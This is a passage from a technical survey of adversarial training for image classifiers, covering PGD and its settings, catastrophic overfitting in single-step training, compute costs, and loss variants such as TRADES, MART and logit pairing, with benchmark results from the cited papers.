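Along a straight line between two of the scattered peaks, the loss dips in the middle but stays well above the loss at a random allowed point. Some of PGD's perturbations pointed against the gradient at the original image, the only gradient FGSM uses.

Trained with PGD, their MNIST network classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried, with a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary network of the same design scored 6.4% against FGSM alone. On CIFAR-10, at the usual budget of 8/255, the robust network had 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. The same architecture reaches 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training.

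### Does PGD stand for all first-order attacks?

A first-order attack uses only the gradient of the loss. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no such attack would raise the loss much higher than PGD does, so a network trained to withstand PGD should withstand all first-order attacks. They compared this to cryptography, where a cipher only has to resist attackers with a realistic amount of computing time. Most optimization in machine learning is first-order, so the conjecture would cover most practical attackers.

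The conjecture has held up well for the CIFAR-10 network they trained, which lost less than two points of robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but less well for other models. Croce and Hein compared PGD with APGD, their self-adjusting version, on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. The best fixed-step setting of PGD on the cross-entropy loss left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%. APGD, which is also a first-order attack, reduced this to 48.53% using a different loss. Some of these models mask their gradients, which the original experiments on ordinary and PGD-trained networks did not cover. The conjecture therefore looks roughly right for networks trained against PGD, but plain PGD is not a reliable test of defences built in other ways.

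### The attack's settings

**Number of steps.** Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of two pixel levels each on CIFAR-10 and with 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) assume a near-exact attack in their convergence proof, but they found almost no difference in final robustness when they trained CIFAR-10 networks with 10 to 40 steps of ε/6. The allowed region is 2ε wide, so 12 such steps can cross it from any starting point. Extra steps matter more in testing, where the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 50.0% accuracy against a seven-step attack and 45.8% against a 20-step attack.

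**Step size.** With the number of steps fixed at 20, Wang and colleagues got the best robustness from steps of ε/2 or ε/4, and the worst from ε/8. APGD adjusts the step size automatically, starting at 2ε and checking progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss found has stalled, it halves the step and resumes from the point with the highest loss. In the sine example, this would end the alternation between 0.50 and 0.75.

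In testing, restarting the attack from new random points can strengthen it more than adding steps. On MNIST, accuracy was 93.2% against one run of 40 steps, 91.8% against one run of 100 steps, and 90.4% against 20 runs of 40 steps. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit from restarts in training, because each image already gets a new random start each time it comes up.

**Choice of loss.** Cross-entropy is the usual choice, but its gradient can vanish when the model is very confident. The C&W loss, named after Carlini and Wagner, is the margin that BETA also maximizes. Croce and Hein's DLR loss divides this margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so rescaling the scores doesn't change the loss. In their comparison, switching the best fixed-step PGD from cross-entropy to either loss lowered average robust accuracy by more than four points. Switching from that PGD to APGD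 with the same loss lowered it by only one or two points. These results are for attacks used in testing. PGD training generally keeps cross-entropy, although a later variant, TRADES, maximizes a Kullback–Leibler loss in its attack.

**Batch normalization.** In training mode, a batch-normalization layer uses the mean and variance of the current batch and adds them to a running average. In evaluation mode, it uses the stored average. If the attack runs in training mode, every intermediate image it produces contributes to the average that the network uses at test time. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared the two modes on six architectures. Running the attack in evaluation mode raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points and changed accuracy under AutoAttack by no more than 0.35 points in either direction.

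Weight decay, a setting outside the attack that shrinks the weights slightly at each update, had a much larger effect. Pang and colleagues found three values in use across earlier papers. On a large network, raising weight decay from the lowest value to the highest increased accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.43% to 52.19%. If a new attack appears to improve training by two or three points, the gain may therefore come from something else in the set-up.

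### Stopping when the attack cycles

The alternation in the sine example also happens in real networks. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) noticed that PGD with a fixed step often circles among a few points on the boundary of the allowed region, apparently moving toward a maximum just outside it. Because each PGD step depends only on the current point, an attack that returns to an earlier point will repeat the same path forever. They therefore store a short fingerprint of every perturbation and stop the attack as soon as one recurs.

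Doldo and colleagues tested the early stop for evaluation. On 12 models from RobustBench, with up to 1,000 steps per image, it gave exactly the same robust accuracy as full PGD. It saved up to 96% of the steps, but less than 2% for two of the models. Their conclusion mentions faster adversarial training only as a possibility, and the gain there would probably be small. Even for the model where PGD cycled soonest, the attack ran for a median of 33 steps before stopping on images that resisted it, while attacks used in training usually run for about ten.

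They also report that plain PGD often beats APGD, which conflicts with Croce and Hein's results. On four of seven CIFAR models, PGD reduced robust accuracy to more than seven points below the level APGD reached, with both attacks using cross-entropy loss. With the same loss, Croce and Hein found that APGD beat the best of six PGD variants on 32 of 43 models, and the average gap was less than one point. Such a large reversal may come from a difference in set-up, and someone would need to rerun the comparison independently before it could justify preferring PGD.

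Doldo and colleagues save further steps by stopping the attack as soon as an image fools the model. This is harmless in evaluation, where any error counts, but in training it changes the image the model learns from. Some researchers have proposed stopping early for that reason.

### Weaker and scheduled attacks

Wang and colleagues argued that the attack should start weak and grow stronger. To control its strength, they needed a measure of how close an attack had come to a maximum. Theirs takes the gradient g at the current altered image x′ and calculates how much further the loss would rise if it kept the same slope up to the best corner of the allowed region:

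c(x′) = ε‖g‖₁ − (x′ − x)·g

In the sine example, this gives 5.94 at FGSM's point and 0.11 at δ = 0.5, but it also gives exactly zero at δ = −1, the trap with a loss of −0.14. The measure shows whether an attack has reached a peak, but not whether that peak is the highest. This matters less if the peaks in real networks are all about equally high, as Mądry and colleagues found.

When Wang and colleagues used FGSM for the first 20 of 120 passes through the training data and PGD afterwards, the network was more robust than one trained with PGD throughout. They suggest that very hard examples early in training may lead a network to learn needlessly complex features. Their full method stops the attack on each image once c, a measure of how far the attack is from converging, falls below a threshold that decreases to zero as training proceeds. On a small network, the method raised accuracy against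 20-step PGD from 40.02% to 42.40%, and clean accuracy from 66.31% to 72.17%.

In *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) weaken the attack throughout training. They argue that a full PGD attack pushes images so far across the decision boundary that they land among images of another class. In a small network trained on two classes, the internal representations of altered images overlapped heavily between classes, while those of clean images did not. Their "friendly" training therefore looks for the altered image with the lowest loss among those that the model confidently gets wrong. In practice, they stop PGD τ steps after the first misclassification, with τ between 0 and 3. A more robust model takes more steps to fool, so the attack lengthens as training goes on.

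The table below compares the methods on wide residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, all tested with a perturbation budget of about 8/255. The second row shows an earlier method that adds PGD steps over time.

| Attack used in training | Clean | 20-step PGD | C&W attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| PGD with more steps over time | 77.43% | 46.06% | 42.28% |
| Threshold on c | 85.03% | 48.70% | 47.27% |
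| Friendly, training budget 8/255 | 89.34% | 46.13% | 46.82% |
| Friendly, training budget 16/255 | 87.00% | 49.86% | 48.65% |

Friendly training's most useful property is that it tolerates a larger budget, as the last row shows. In a separate test on a smaller network, ordinary PGD training broke down at training budgets above about 0.06, or 15 levels, while friendly training kept working. Zhang and colleagues conclude that robustness need not reduce clean accuracy, but their results don't support this, since 89.34% is still about six points below the 95.2% that such a network reaches without adversarial training.

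The table also has no AutoAttack results. Pang and colleagues tested the early-stopping rule against AutoAttack, using a smaller network and the 8/255 budget. Stopping the attack early, which weakens it, raised clean accuracy from 82.52% to about 86% but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.51% to between 45.96% and 46.6%. Accuracy against ten-step PGD fell by less than a point, so the PGD test missed most of the loss in robustness. Pang and colleagues also tried raising the budget gradually from zero over the first 10 to 20 passes, and accuracy under AutoAttack stayed within 0.35 points of the result from training at the full budget throughout.

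## Single-step training, its sudden failure, and the cost in compute

*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports that training one wide residual network on CIFAR-10 against a seven-step PGD attack takes about four days on a single graphics processor (GPU). It adds that only laboratories with hundreds of GPUs could train robust models on ImageNet. Nearly all of the time that adversarial training adds is spent on the attack, so the obvious way to speed it up is to use fewer attack steps, with one as the minimum. Single-step training can produce models almost as robust as PGD training does, but that robustness can vanish within a single pass through the data.

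### Counting the passes

By the usual K + 1 rule, PGD training with a ten-step attack takes 11 times as much compute as ordinary training. But in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues put the figure at nine times.

The two figures differ because backward passes are not all equally expensive. Take one forward pass as the unit. The backward pass of an ordinary training step costs about two units, because it computes gradients for the weights as well as for the signals between layers, so the whole step costs three. An attack step holds the weights fixed and needs no gradients for them. Its backward pass costs about one unit, and the whole attack step costs two. Bartoldson and colleagues train with TRADES, a loss that compares the model's outputs on the clean and the altered image, which adds a little more:

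| Part of one training step | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Ten attack steps, at 2 each | 20 |
| Clean outputs for the attack to use | 1 |
| Forward passes on the clean and altered images | 2 |
| Backward pass over both | 4 |
| Total | 27 |

With TRADES, the total is 27 / 3 = 9 times an ordinary step. Without it, the total would be 20 + 3 = 23, or 7.7 times an ordinary step, and for K steps the factor is 1 + 2K/3. The K + 1 rule overstates the arithmetic because it counts each attack step as a full training step. Actual running times fall between the two estimates. Shafahi and colleagues timed seven-step training at 6.9 times ordinary training, compared with 5.7 from the formula and 8 from the rule.

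### Reusing gradients

A backward pass that computes the weight gradients can also return the gradient for the image with almost no extra computation. Shafahi and colleagues use both gradients in each pass to update the weights and move the perturbation by one full-size step, so the attack needs no separate passes. Because each image gets only one attack step per visit, they train on the same mini-batch m times in a row, and divide the number of epochs (runs through the training data) by m to keep the total computation constant. The perturbation left over from one mini-batch is the starting point for the next.

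They called this "free" training and tested it on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget:

| Training | Clean | 20-step PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45% | 33.92% | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.83% | 41.15% | 800 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.94% | 46.31% | 785 |
| Seven-step PGD | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 |

With m = 8, free training matched the robustness of PGD training in about a seventh of the time but lost 1.3 points of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, it improved both robustness and clean accuracy. On ImageNet, training a model that kept 40% accuracy against PGD attacks took about two days on four GPUs, whereas two earlier projects had used 53 and 128 GPUs.

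"Free" is relative to a slow baseline, though, since the ordinary run in the table took 13 hours. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, object that free training still needs over ten hours on CIFAR-10, while a well-tuned ordinary run takes minutes. Free training is still in use, and *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses it for all its robust models.

*You Only Propagate Once* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reduces the computation needed for attack steps. Its method, YOPO, relies on the fact that a perturbation enters the network only through the first layer. By the chain rule, the image gradient is the gradient of the loss with respect to the first layer's output, multiplied by the gradient of that output with respect to the image. Only the first factor requires a pass through the whole network. YOPO computes it once, holds it fixed for n attack steps through the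 first layer alone, and repeats this cycle m times before updating the weights. YOPO-5-3 therefore takes 15 attack steps with about as much computation as five full passes. The method approximates everything above the first layer as linear during each set of n steps.

YOPO-3-5 reached 87.27% clean accuracy and 43.04% against 20-step PGD in 299 minutes, on a wider network and with larger batches than in the table. YOPO-5-3 was more robust, with 47.98% against the same attack. When Shafahi and colleagues matched that network and batch size, free training reached 48.03%, so the two methods are about equally robust. Zhang and colleagues report that YOPO takes about two thirds as long as free training, and a fifth to a quarter as long as PGD training.

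### One step from a random start

By the count above, training on FGSM examples takes 2 + 3 = 5 units of compute, or 1.7 times as much as an ordinary step. Researchers had mostly given up on it because the resulting networks resisted few attacks other than FGSM. Wong and colleagues revived it with a small change. They start at a random point within the budget, take one FGSM step, and clip the result back into the budget.

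Whether a random start helps depends on the perturbation budget. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (Mehouachi and Jabari, 2025) collects results for a network fine-tuned on ImageNet for 15 epochs and tested with 50-step PGD. At 2/255, plain FGSM training gives 38.21% robust accuracy, slightly more than the 36.86% with a random start. At 6/255, training with a random start gives 16.49%, while plain FGSM gives 0.08%, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes.

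### Catastrophic overfitting

The 0.08% is a case of catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse of robustness to multi-step attacks during single-step training. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tracked one such run on CIFAR-10 update by update. For thousands of updates, accuracy against FGSM stayed close to accuracy against PGD, but around update 3,825 the two diverged. In such a collapse, FGSM accuracy jumps, sometimes above the accuracy on clean images, while PGD accuracy drops to nearly zero, often within a single epoch. Most single-step methods can't recover afterwards. A developer who measures accuracy only against the training attack would think the model had improved, so it helps to run a few PGD steps on a held-out batch periodically.

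Robust overfitting is a different and much slower problem, a late drop in robust test accuracy that also affects PGD training. It creates a gap in robust accuracy between training and test images, whereas catastrophic overfitting creates a gap between accuracy under two attacks, even on the training images. Mehouachi and Jabari saw the difference in 200-epoch runs, where their method showed a gradual decline but no collapse.

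Label leaking, a term from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio's work on ImageNet, can be confused with catastrophic overfitting because accuracy on FGSM examples can exceed clean accuracy in both. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its step, which is so simple and predictable that a network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. To prevent this, they computed the step from the model's own prediction. Label leaking can make FGSM accuracy misleadingly high, whereas the defining sign of catastrophic overfitting is a fall in PGD accuracy.

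### Why the collapse happens

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) gives the leading explanation for this sudden failure. FGSM finds the exact worst-case perturbation only if the loss is linear across the whole budget. If the loss curves, the step can overshoot a peak and land where the loss is low, as in the sin(3δ) example. Training on that point lowers the loss where it was already low and doesn't reduce the peak.

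Teymourian and colleagues found this shape in a collapsed model that they had trained with FGSM at 8/255 and then attacked with FGSM steps of other sizes. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255, so a smaller step in the same direction did more damage. They call the pattern epsilon overfitting and attribute it to training perturbations that are always large and the same size. This is a more specific version of the linearity explanation because it includes where the loss bends.

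Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, proposes other causes. One is abnormal adversarial examples, altered images that have a lower loss than the originals. Training on them distorts the decision boundary further, which produces more of them. Lin also finds that collapsing networks form "pseudo-robust shortcuts", which let them withstand the training attack without real robustness. Adaptive perturbations of the weights can break up these shortcuts. Lin proposes more broadly that ordinary, robust and catastrophic overfitting all involve excessive memorization of particular training patterns.

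Mehouachi and Jabari measure how the gradient spreads over the image. They divide its ℓ1 norm by its ℓ2 norm and square the result, which gives roughly the number of pixel values that contribute substantially to the gradient. For a CIFAR-10 image, this participation ratio lies between 1 and 3,072. If it is 100, the FGSM step points almost 80 degrees away from the gradient, because FGSM changes all 3,072 values by the same amount even though only about 100 of them matter. The ratio falls sharply when the collapse begins.

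They also observe that training under an ℓ2 budget doesn't collapse, but this may be because the attack was much smaller. Their ℓ2 budget was 32/255, or about 0.13, while an ℓ∞ step of 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, nearly 14 times as long.

The order of events is a partial test of these ideas. In the run that Teymourian and colleagues tracked, gradients at different points near an image began to lose alignment around update 3,775, about 50 updates before the accuracies split. The share of abnormal examples rose only later, which suggests that they are a symptom. But a different measure of non-linearity also changed late, so the order may partly reflect how sensitive each measure is. Interventions don't identify the cause either, because penalizing curvature, suppressing abnormal examples and shrinking the step have all prevented collapses on CIFAR-10. These ideas most likely describe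 different aspects of one process, in which the loss bends along the training attack's direction. Nobody has yet explained why that process starts when it does.

### Remedies and their prices

The random start adds almost no computation, but it fails at larger perturbation budgets. In Lin's experiments with a budget of 16/255, a network trained this way collapsed in the ninth epoch.

GradAlign, from Andriushchenko and Flammarion, penalizes differences in direction between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a nearby point. This targets the presumed cause directly, but it requires extra backward passes, which reduce the compute saved by single-step training. ELLE, a later penalty on local non-linearity, was designed to be more efficient, but Teymourian and colleagues found that it still used substantially more compute than the fastest methods.

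**N-FGSM**, from de Jorge and colleagues (2022), enlarges the random noise and skips the clipping afterwards. It adds almost no compute, but it makes the training images noisier, which can lower clean accuracy. On ImageNet at 6/255 it reached 17.12%, slightly above the ordinary random start.

**Adaptive ℓp-FGSM**, the method of Mehouachi and Jabari, changes the shape of the step. With g for the gradient and q defined by 1/p + 1/q = 1, the perturbation is

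δ = ε · sign(g) · (|g| / ‖g‖_q)^(q−1)

As p grows, q approaches 1, the last factor approaches 1, and the formula becomes FGSM. At p = 2 the step points along the gradient. The method picks p separately for every image and lowers it when the gradient is concentrated on a few pixels. A low p prevents the collapse but yields less ℓ∞ robustness, partly because the perturbation gets shorter. Training takes 1.02 times as much compute as with FGSM, and robust accuracy on ImageNet at 6/255 rises to 19.79%, although the figures for the older methods come from another paper. On CIFAR-10 the method came within half a point of the best single-step methods, with 49.62% under AutoAttack, but only after Mehouachi and Jabari added a noisy start and another loss term, which rather weakens the claim that the norm alone is enough.

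**SORA** adjusts the length of the step instead. It compares the gradient g before the attack step with the gradient g′ after it, which the weight update computes anyway apart from one extra layer. The comparison is v = sign(g)·g′ / ‖g‖₁. On a linear loss the gradient doesn't change, so v = 1. If the loss bends downwards along the step, v falls. For a quadratic loss, a trial step of length α gives the position of the peak as α/(1 − v). SORA replaces α by a constant:

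step = 0.02 / (1 − v), but never more than 2ε

At ε = 8/255, the step is capped at about 0.063, which it reaches whenever v is above 0.68. The step is 0.04 at v = 0.5 and 0.02 at v = 0. SORA smooths v over many batches and uses the smoothed value to compute the step length for the next batch. It then draws each pixel's step at random between zero and that length.

### What happened on PathMNIST

Teymourian and colleagues tested the methods on PathMNIST, a set of small medical images of tissue, and on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Both tests used an 8/255 budget and the same type of network. AAER in the table is Lin's penalty on abnormal examples.

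| Method | PathMNIST clean | PathMNIST AutoAttack | ImageNet-100 clean | ImageNet-100 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.54% | 0.42% | 15.98% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 74.86% | 1.90% | 49.38% | 15.52% |
| AAER | 81.43% | 1.89% | 48.26% | 17.18% |
| SORA | 84.88% | 35.54% | 57.26% | 18.56% |

N-FGSM scores 33.64 points below SORA on PathMNIST but only about three points below on ImageNet-100. The model has almost no robustness, which can't be seen from its clean accuracy of 74.86%.

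Every method ran with one fixed configuration, which for the older methods was the best one reported in earlier work. Most of those settings come from CIFAR-10 and similar benchmarks, which could explain poor results on other data, so Teymourian and colleagues searched for better ones. For some methods they found none that worked on PathMNIST, and for others the settings that worked there did much worse on CIFAR-10. SORA's own step size helps explain this. On CIFAR-10 it stayed at its maximum for almost the whole run, while on PathMNIST it kept changing. CIFAR-10 hardly tests whether a method can cope with a curved loss, so success there is weak evidence that a method will work on harder data.

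Tuning can cancel the compute savings of single-step training. A ten-step PGD run takes 7.7 times as much compute as an ordinary run and a single-step run takes 1.7 times as much, so using five single-step runs to find a safe setting takes more compute than one PGD run.

SORA's advantage still needs independent confirmation, since its developers chose the datasets and ran the baselines. In their ablation, adapting the step length seems to matter far more than varying it randomly between pixels, so the part of the theory about random variation has less support. On PathMNIST, removing the adaptive step length cut accuracy against ten-step PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%, while removing the random variation only cut it to 45.35%.

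### Sparse attacks

A sparse attacker may change only a few pixels, up to a cap called the ℓ0 budget, but may change them by any amount. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, allowed 20 pixels on CIFAR-10 and tested with a set of sparse attacks modelled on AutoAttack. Robust accuracy was 36.2% after training with a 20-step sparse attack, but 0.0% after training with a one-step version.

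Clean accuracy swings throughout training in this failure, rather than showing one sharp break as in the ℓ∞ case. Smaller steps don't reveal the weakness either. One collapsed model had 77.5% clean accuracy and 90.4% against the one-step attack, and its accuracy never fell below 69.1% at the points tested on the line between the clean and altered images, yet the full battery of attacks fooled it on every image. The one-step attack had changed the wrong pixels, and adjusting its step size could not correct that. Zhong and colleagues accordingly found GradAlign and adaptive step sizes ineffective or insufficient here. They did not test SORA, which came later, but it also adjusts only the step size.

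Training with 20 attack steps also collapsed unless the attack stopped as soon as it fooled the model. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the loss as a function of the weights, which is much more jagged under sparse attacks than under attacks in the other norms, even when the attacker may change only one pixel. A small weight update can abruptly change which pixels are most damaging to alter, and the training gradient then changes abruptly too.

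Fast-LS-ℓ0 counters the sudden failure of single-step training by smoothing the loss. It replaces the single correct label with soft labels, which spread some probability over the other classes, mixes the loss on clean images with the loss on altered ones, and adds the noise from N-FGSM. The soft labels matter most. In one-step training, soft labels built from the model's past predictions gave 29.3% robust accuracy, compared with 2.6% for the mixed loss alone and 0.3% for the noise alone. The full combination reached 63.0% in 50 minutes, while the best 20-step training with the same additions reached 65.5% in 5 hours and 22 minutes.

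## Replacement losses, from TRADES to logit pairing

The soft labels that stabilize training against sparse attacks change the loss but not the attack. Researchers have also replaced the loss because plain adversarial training minimizes cross-entropy only on attacked inputs, which doesn't separate images the model would get wrong anyway from images it gets wrong only when attacked. The loss therefore has no setting that lets a developer accept more mistakes of one kind to get fewer of the other.

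### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separated the two kinds. Robust error is one minus the exact robust accuracy. Each input it counts is either wrong already, or right but close enough to the decision boundary for an attack to push it across. No input can be both, so

robust error = natural error + boundary error

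The main TRADES model for CIFAR-10 has 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% accuracy against 20-step PGD. Its natural error is therefore 15.08%, and its boundary error is at least 28.31%.

Both errors are counts of mistakes, so training needs a smooth upper bound on each. In the two-class case, the model outputs a score f(x), the label y is +1 or −1, and the model errs when f(x)·y is zero or negative. Let φ be a decreasing, nonnegative function with φ(0) ≥ 1, such as φ(z) = log₂(1 + e^(−z)). Then φ(f(x)·y) is at least 1 on every mistake, so its average is at least the natural error.

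The boundary error works the same way. An attack that pushes x across the boundary to x′ flips the sign of the score, so f(x)·f(x′) is zero or negative, and φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ) is at least 1 for any positive λ. This term uses the model's prediction on the clean input in place of the label.

Zhang and colleagues proved a sharper version of this bound and showed that it is almost exact for some data distributions. They also checked it on distinguishing handwritten 1s from 3s, where the two sides of the bound differed by less than 0.007. This is weak evidence that the bound is close on harder tasks, since the models had over 99% robust accuracy and there was little error left to bound.

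With more than two classes the method, called TRADES, is a heuristic extension of the proof. In its usual form the loss is

CE(f(x), y) + β · max over δ in S of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) )

Here f(x) is the list of class probabilities, CE is cross-entropy and β is 1/λ. The attack maximizes the KL divergence between the clean and attacked outputs. This divergence and its gradient are both zero at the clean image, so the attack has to start from a tiny random displacement.

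The weight β sets the price of boundary error. Near zero, training is almost ordinary. At very large values, the cheapest model gives the same output everywhere, which leaves it with no boundary to cross. Zhang and colleagues measured the range between on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a fairly small network:

| β | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
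| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

The exchange gets worse as β grows. Going from 3 to 5 costs 2.1 points of clean accuracy and gains one point of robustness.

### What the loss does to one image

Suppose a two-class model gives probabilities (0.9, 0.1) on a clean image and (0.6, 0.4) on the attacked one, with the correct class first.

- The clean loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.105.
- The KL term is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.226.
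- The TRADES loss at β = 6 is 0.105 + 6 × 0.226 = 1.46.
- The loss in plain adversarial training is −ln 0.6 = 0.511.

Where each loss pushes the attacked probability matters more than the loss's total. Plain adversarial training pushes the probability from 0.6 towards 1. The KL term pushes it only towards 0.9, where the divergence is zero.

But the divergence also shrinks if the clean output moves towards the attacked one, and the gradient changes both outputs. On the clean image, cross-entropy raises the correct class's raw score with a strength of 0.1, while the KL term lowers it with a strength of 6 × 0.161 = 0.97. If the two outputs could move independently, the next update would make the model *less* confident on the clean image. The two effects cancel at β ≈ 0.62, well below the values people use. This example shows the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness for a single image,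 but not whether the trade-off is inevitable in general.

### MART and the weighting of examples

TRADES has an awkward effect on images that the model misclassifies before any attack. The KL term then pulls the attacked output towards a wrong answer, and only the clean loss corrects it. MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training, 2020) shifts the emphasis back. As *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) restates it, the loss is

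BCE(f(x + δ), y) + 6 · (1 − p) · KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) )

where p is the probability of the correct class on the clean image. BCE stands for boosted cross-entropy, which adds to the usual −ln(probability of the correct class) a second penalty, −ln(1 − probability of the likeliest wrong class). Both parts use the attacked image, so no term trains on the clean label directly.

The table compares the image above with one the model already gets wrong, whose probabilities are (0.2, 0.8) when clean and (0.1, 0.9) when attacked.

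| Loss | Right when clean | Wrong when clean |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 0.511 | 2.303 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 1.463 | 1.876 |
| MART | 1.157 | 4.818 |

The misclassified image has only 1.3 times the loss of the other image under TRADES, but 4.2 times under MART. MART gives the KL term a weight of 4.8 for the misclassified image and 0.6 for the other.

Later methods differ on how to treat correctly classified images near the boundary. Some give them extra weight, while others weaken the attack on them. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this on CIFAR-10 by identifying correctly classified images that an attack with a tenth of the usual budget could flip. Reducing the perturbations on those images, even to zero, hardly changed the model's final robustness, while doing the same to the remaining images badly damaged it. This suggests that the images closest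 to the boundary are poor candidates for extra weight. It doesn't contradict the TRADES derivation, whose boundary error covers everything within the full budget.

### Rewriting the KL term

If the clean output is held fixed, the KL term is equivalent to adversarial training with soft labels. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) proves that the two losses differ by a constant, so their gradients are identical. In the worked example, cross-entropy on the attacked image with (0.9, 0.1) as the label is 0.551. Subtracting the label's entropy, 0.325, gives the KL term's value of 0.226. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MMARD*, describe TRADES as self-distillation, with one model as both teacher and student. Their own method uses a separate robust teacher and trains the student to match the teacher's output on the attacked image.

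A model's own predictions may not make good labels. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021) reports that hard-label adversarial training reached a lower robust cross-entropy than TRADES on the training data, though soft labels calibrated by other means did help. KL is also a questionable loss for the attack that generates the training images. In the method of *Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2021), it gave less robustness than cross-entropy or a margin loss.

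Other reformulations still compare two outputs but measure the distance between them differently. KL depends on direction. In the worked example, it is 0.226 from clean to attacked but 0.311 the other way. *RegMix* (2025) uses KL in both directions between a model's adversarial outputs, weighting one direction more heavily. *D2R* (2025) combines KL with squared error because KL is very sensitive to small changes in probability. For instance, if the output moves from (0.98, 0.02) to (0.999, 0.001), KL is about a fifth of its value in the worked example, while squared error is about 1/250 of its value there.

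### Adversarial logit pairing

Adversarial logit pairing (ALP), a cruder way of matching outputs, looked like a breakthrough for a few months in 2018. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) observed in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* that plain adversarial training gives the network the same label for an image and its attacked copy, but no information that the two are more alike than any other pair from that class. ALP adds a penalty on the ℓ2 distance between their logits, the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities.

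ALP's reported accuracy on ImageNet was 27.9% against attacks that had a budget of 16/255 and aimed for a chosen wrong class. Training on clean and PGD images without the pairing kept 3.9%, and the best earlier defence kept 1.5%. But no attack in the test took more than ten steps.

Another result in the same paper looks suspicious in hindsight. Kannan and colleagues also trained without adversarial examples, adding noise to clean images and pairing the logits of randomly chosen ones, usually from different classes. This appeared competitive with adversarial training on two datasets, though it is hard to see why making the logits for a picture of a 3 similar to those for a picture of a 7 should protect either.

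In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) ran the attack for longer on the released ImageNet model. Increasing the number of steps from 20 to 100 reduced accuracy considerably. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attacker obtained the chosen wrong class 98.6% of the time. Kannan and colleagues accepted this result but replied that their published figures came from other models, which they had not released. The attack therefore broke the released model but did not test the original 27.9% figure.

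In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained their own versions of the logit pairing models and searched over attack step sizes, step counts and up to 10,000 random restarts. Logit squeezing, in the table, penalizes large logits.

| Dataset and training | Default PGD | Strongest PGD |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 4.1% |
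| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, half attacked images | 95.6% | 88.2% |
| MNIST, half attacked images, with ALP | 97.2% | 89.9% |
| MNIST, attacked images only | 95.2% | 88.0% |
| MNIST, attacked images only, with ALP | 96.6% | 85.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, released ALP model | 31.8% | 3.6% |

The two methods that needed less compute had almost no real robustness. ALP did not undo the robustness of adversarial training, but its gains were small and inconsistent. Each test used 1,000 images, so a difference of 1.7 points is 17 images. On CIFAR-10, ALP gained about three points when half the training images were attacked, and nothing when all of them were. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the gains came from real robustness or from further distortion of the loss.

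Pairing can mask gradients in at least two ways. The simplest is to shrink the logits. Clean logits of (3, 0) and attacked logits of (0, 3) are 4.24 apart. Dividing every logit by ten reduces the distance to 0.42, but the attack still flips the answer. The clean loss discourages this shrinking but doesn't rule it out. The other is to distort the loss surface so that the training attack gets stuck at a point where the outputs happen to agree. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around test images and sometimes found a bumpy surface with a dip close to the image.

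ALP's objective also departs from the min-max form. Its attack raises the label loss (or lowers the loss for a wrong target), while the weight update minimizes a sum that includes the logit distance. The attack therefore doesn't search for the inputs that maximize this sum, and Danskin's theorem gives no reason to expect the update to reduce the sum's worst-case value.

### Gradient masking in TRADES

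TRADES keeps the min-max form because its attack maximizes the divergence, which is the only part of the loss that depends on the perturbation. Zhang and colleagues named this among the differences from ALP, but keeping the min-max form is not sufficient protection.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with β = 3, changing only the random seed:

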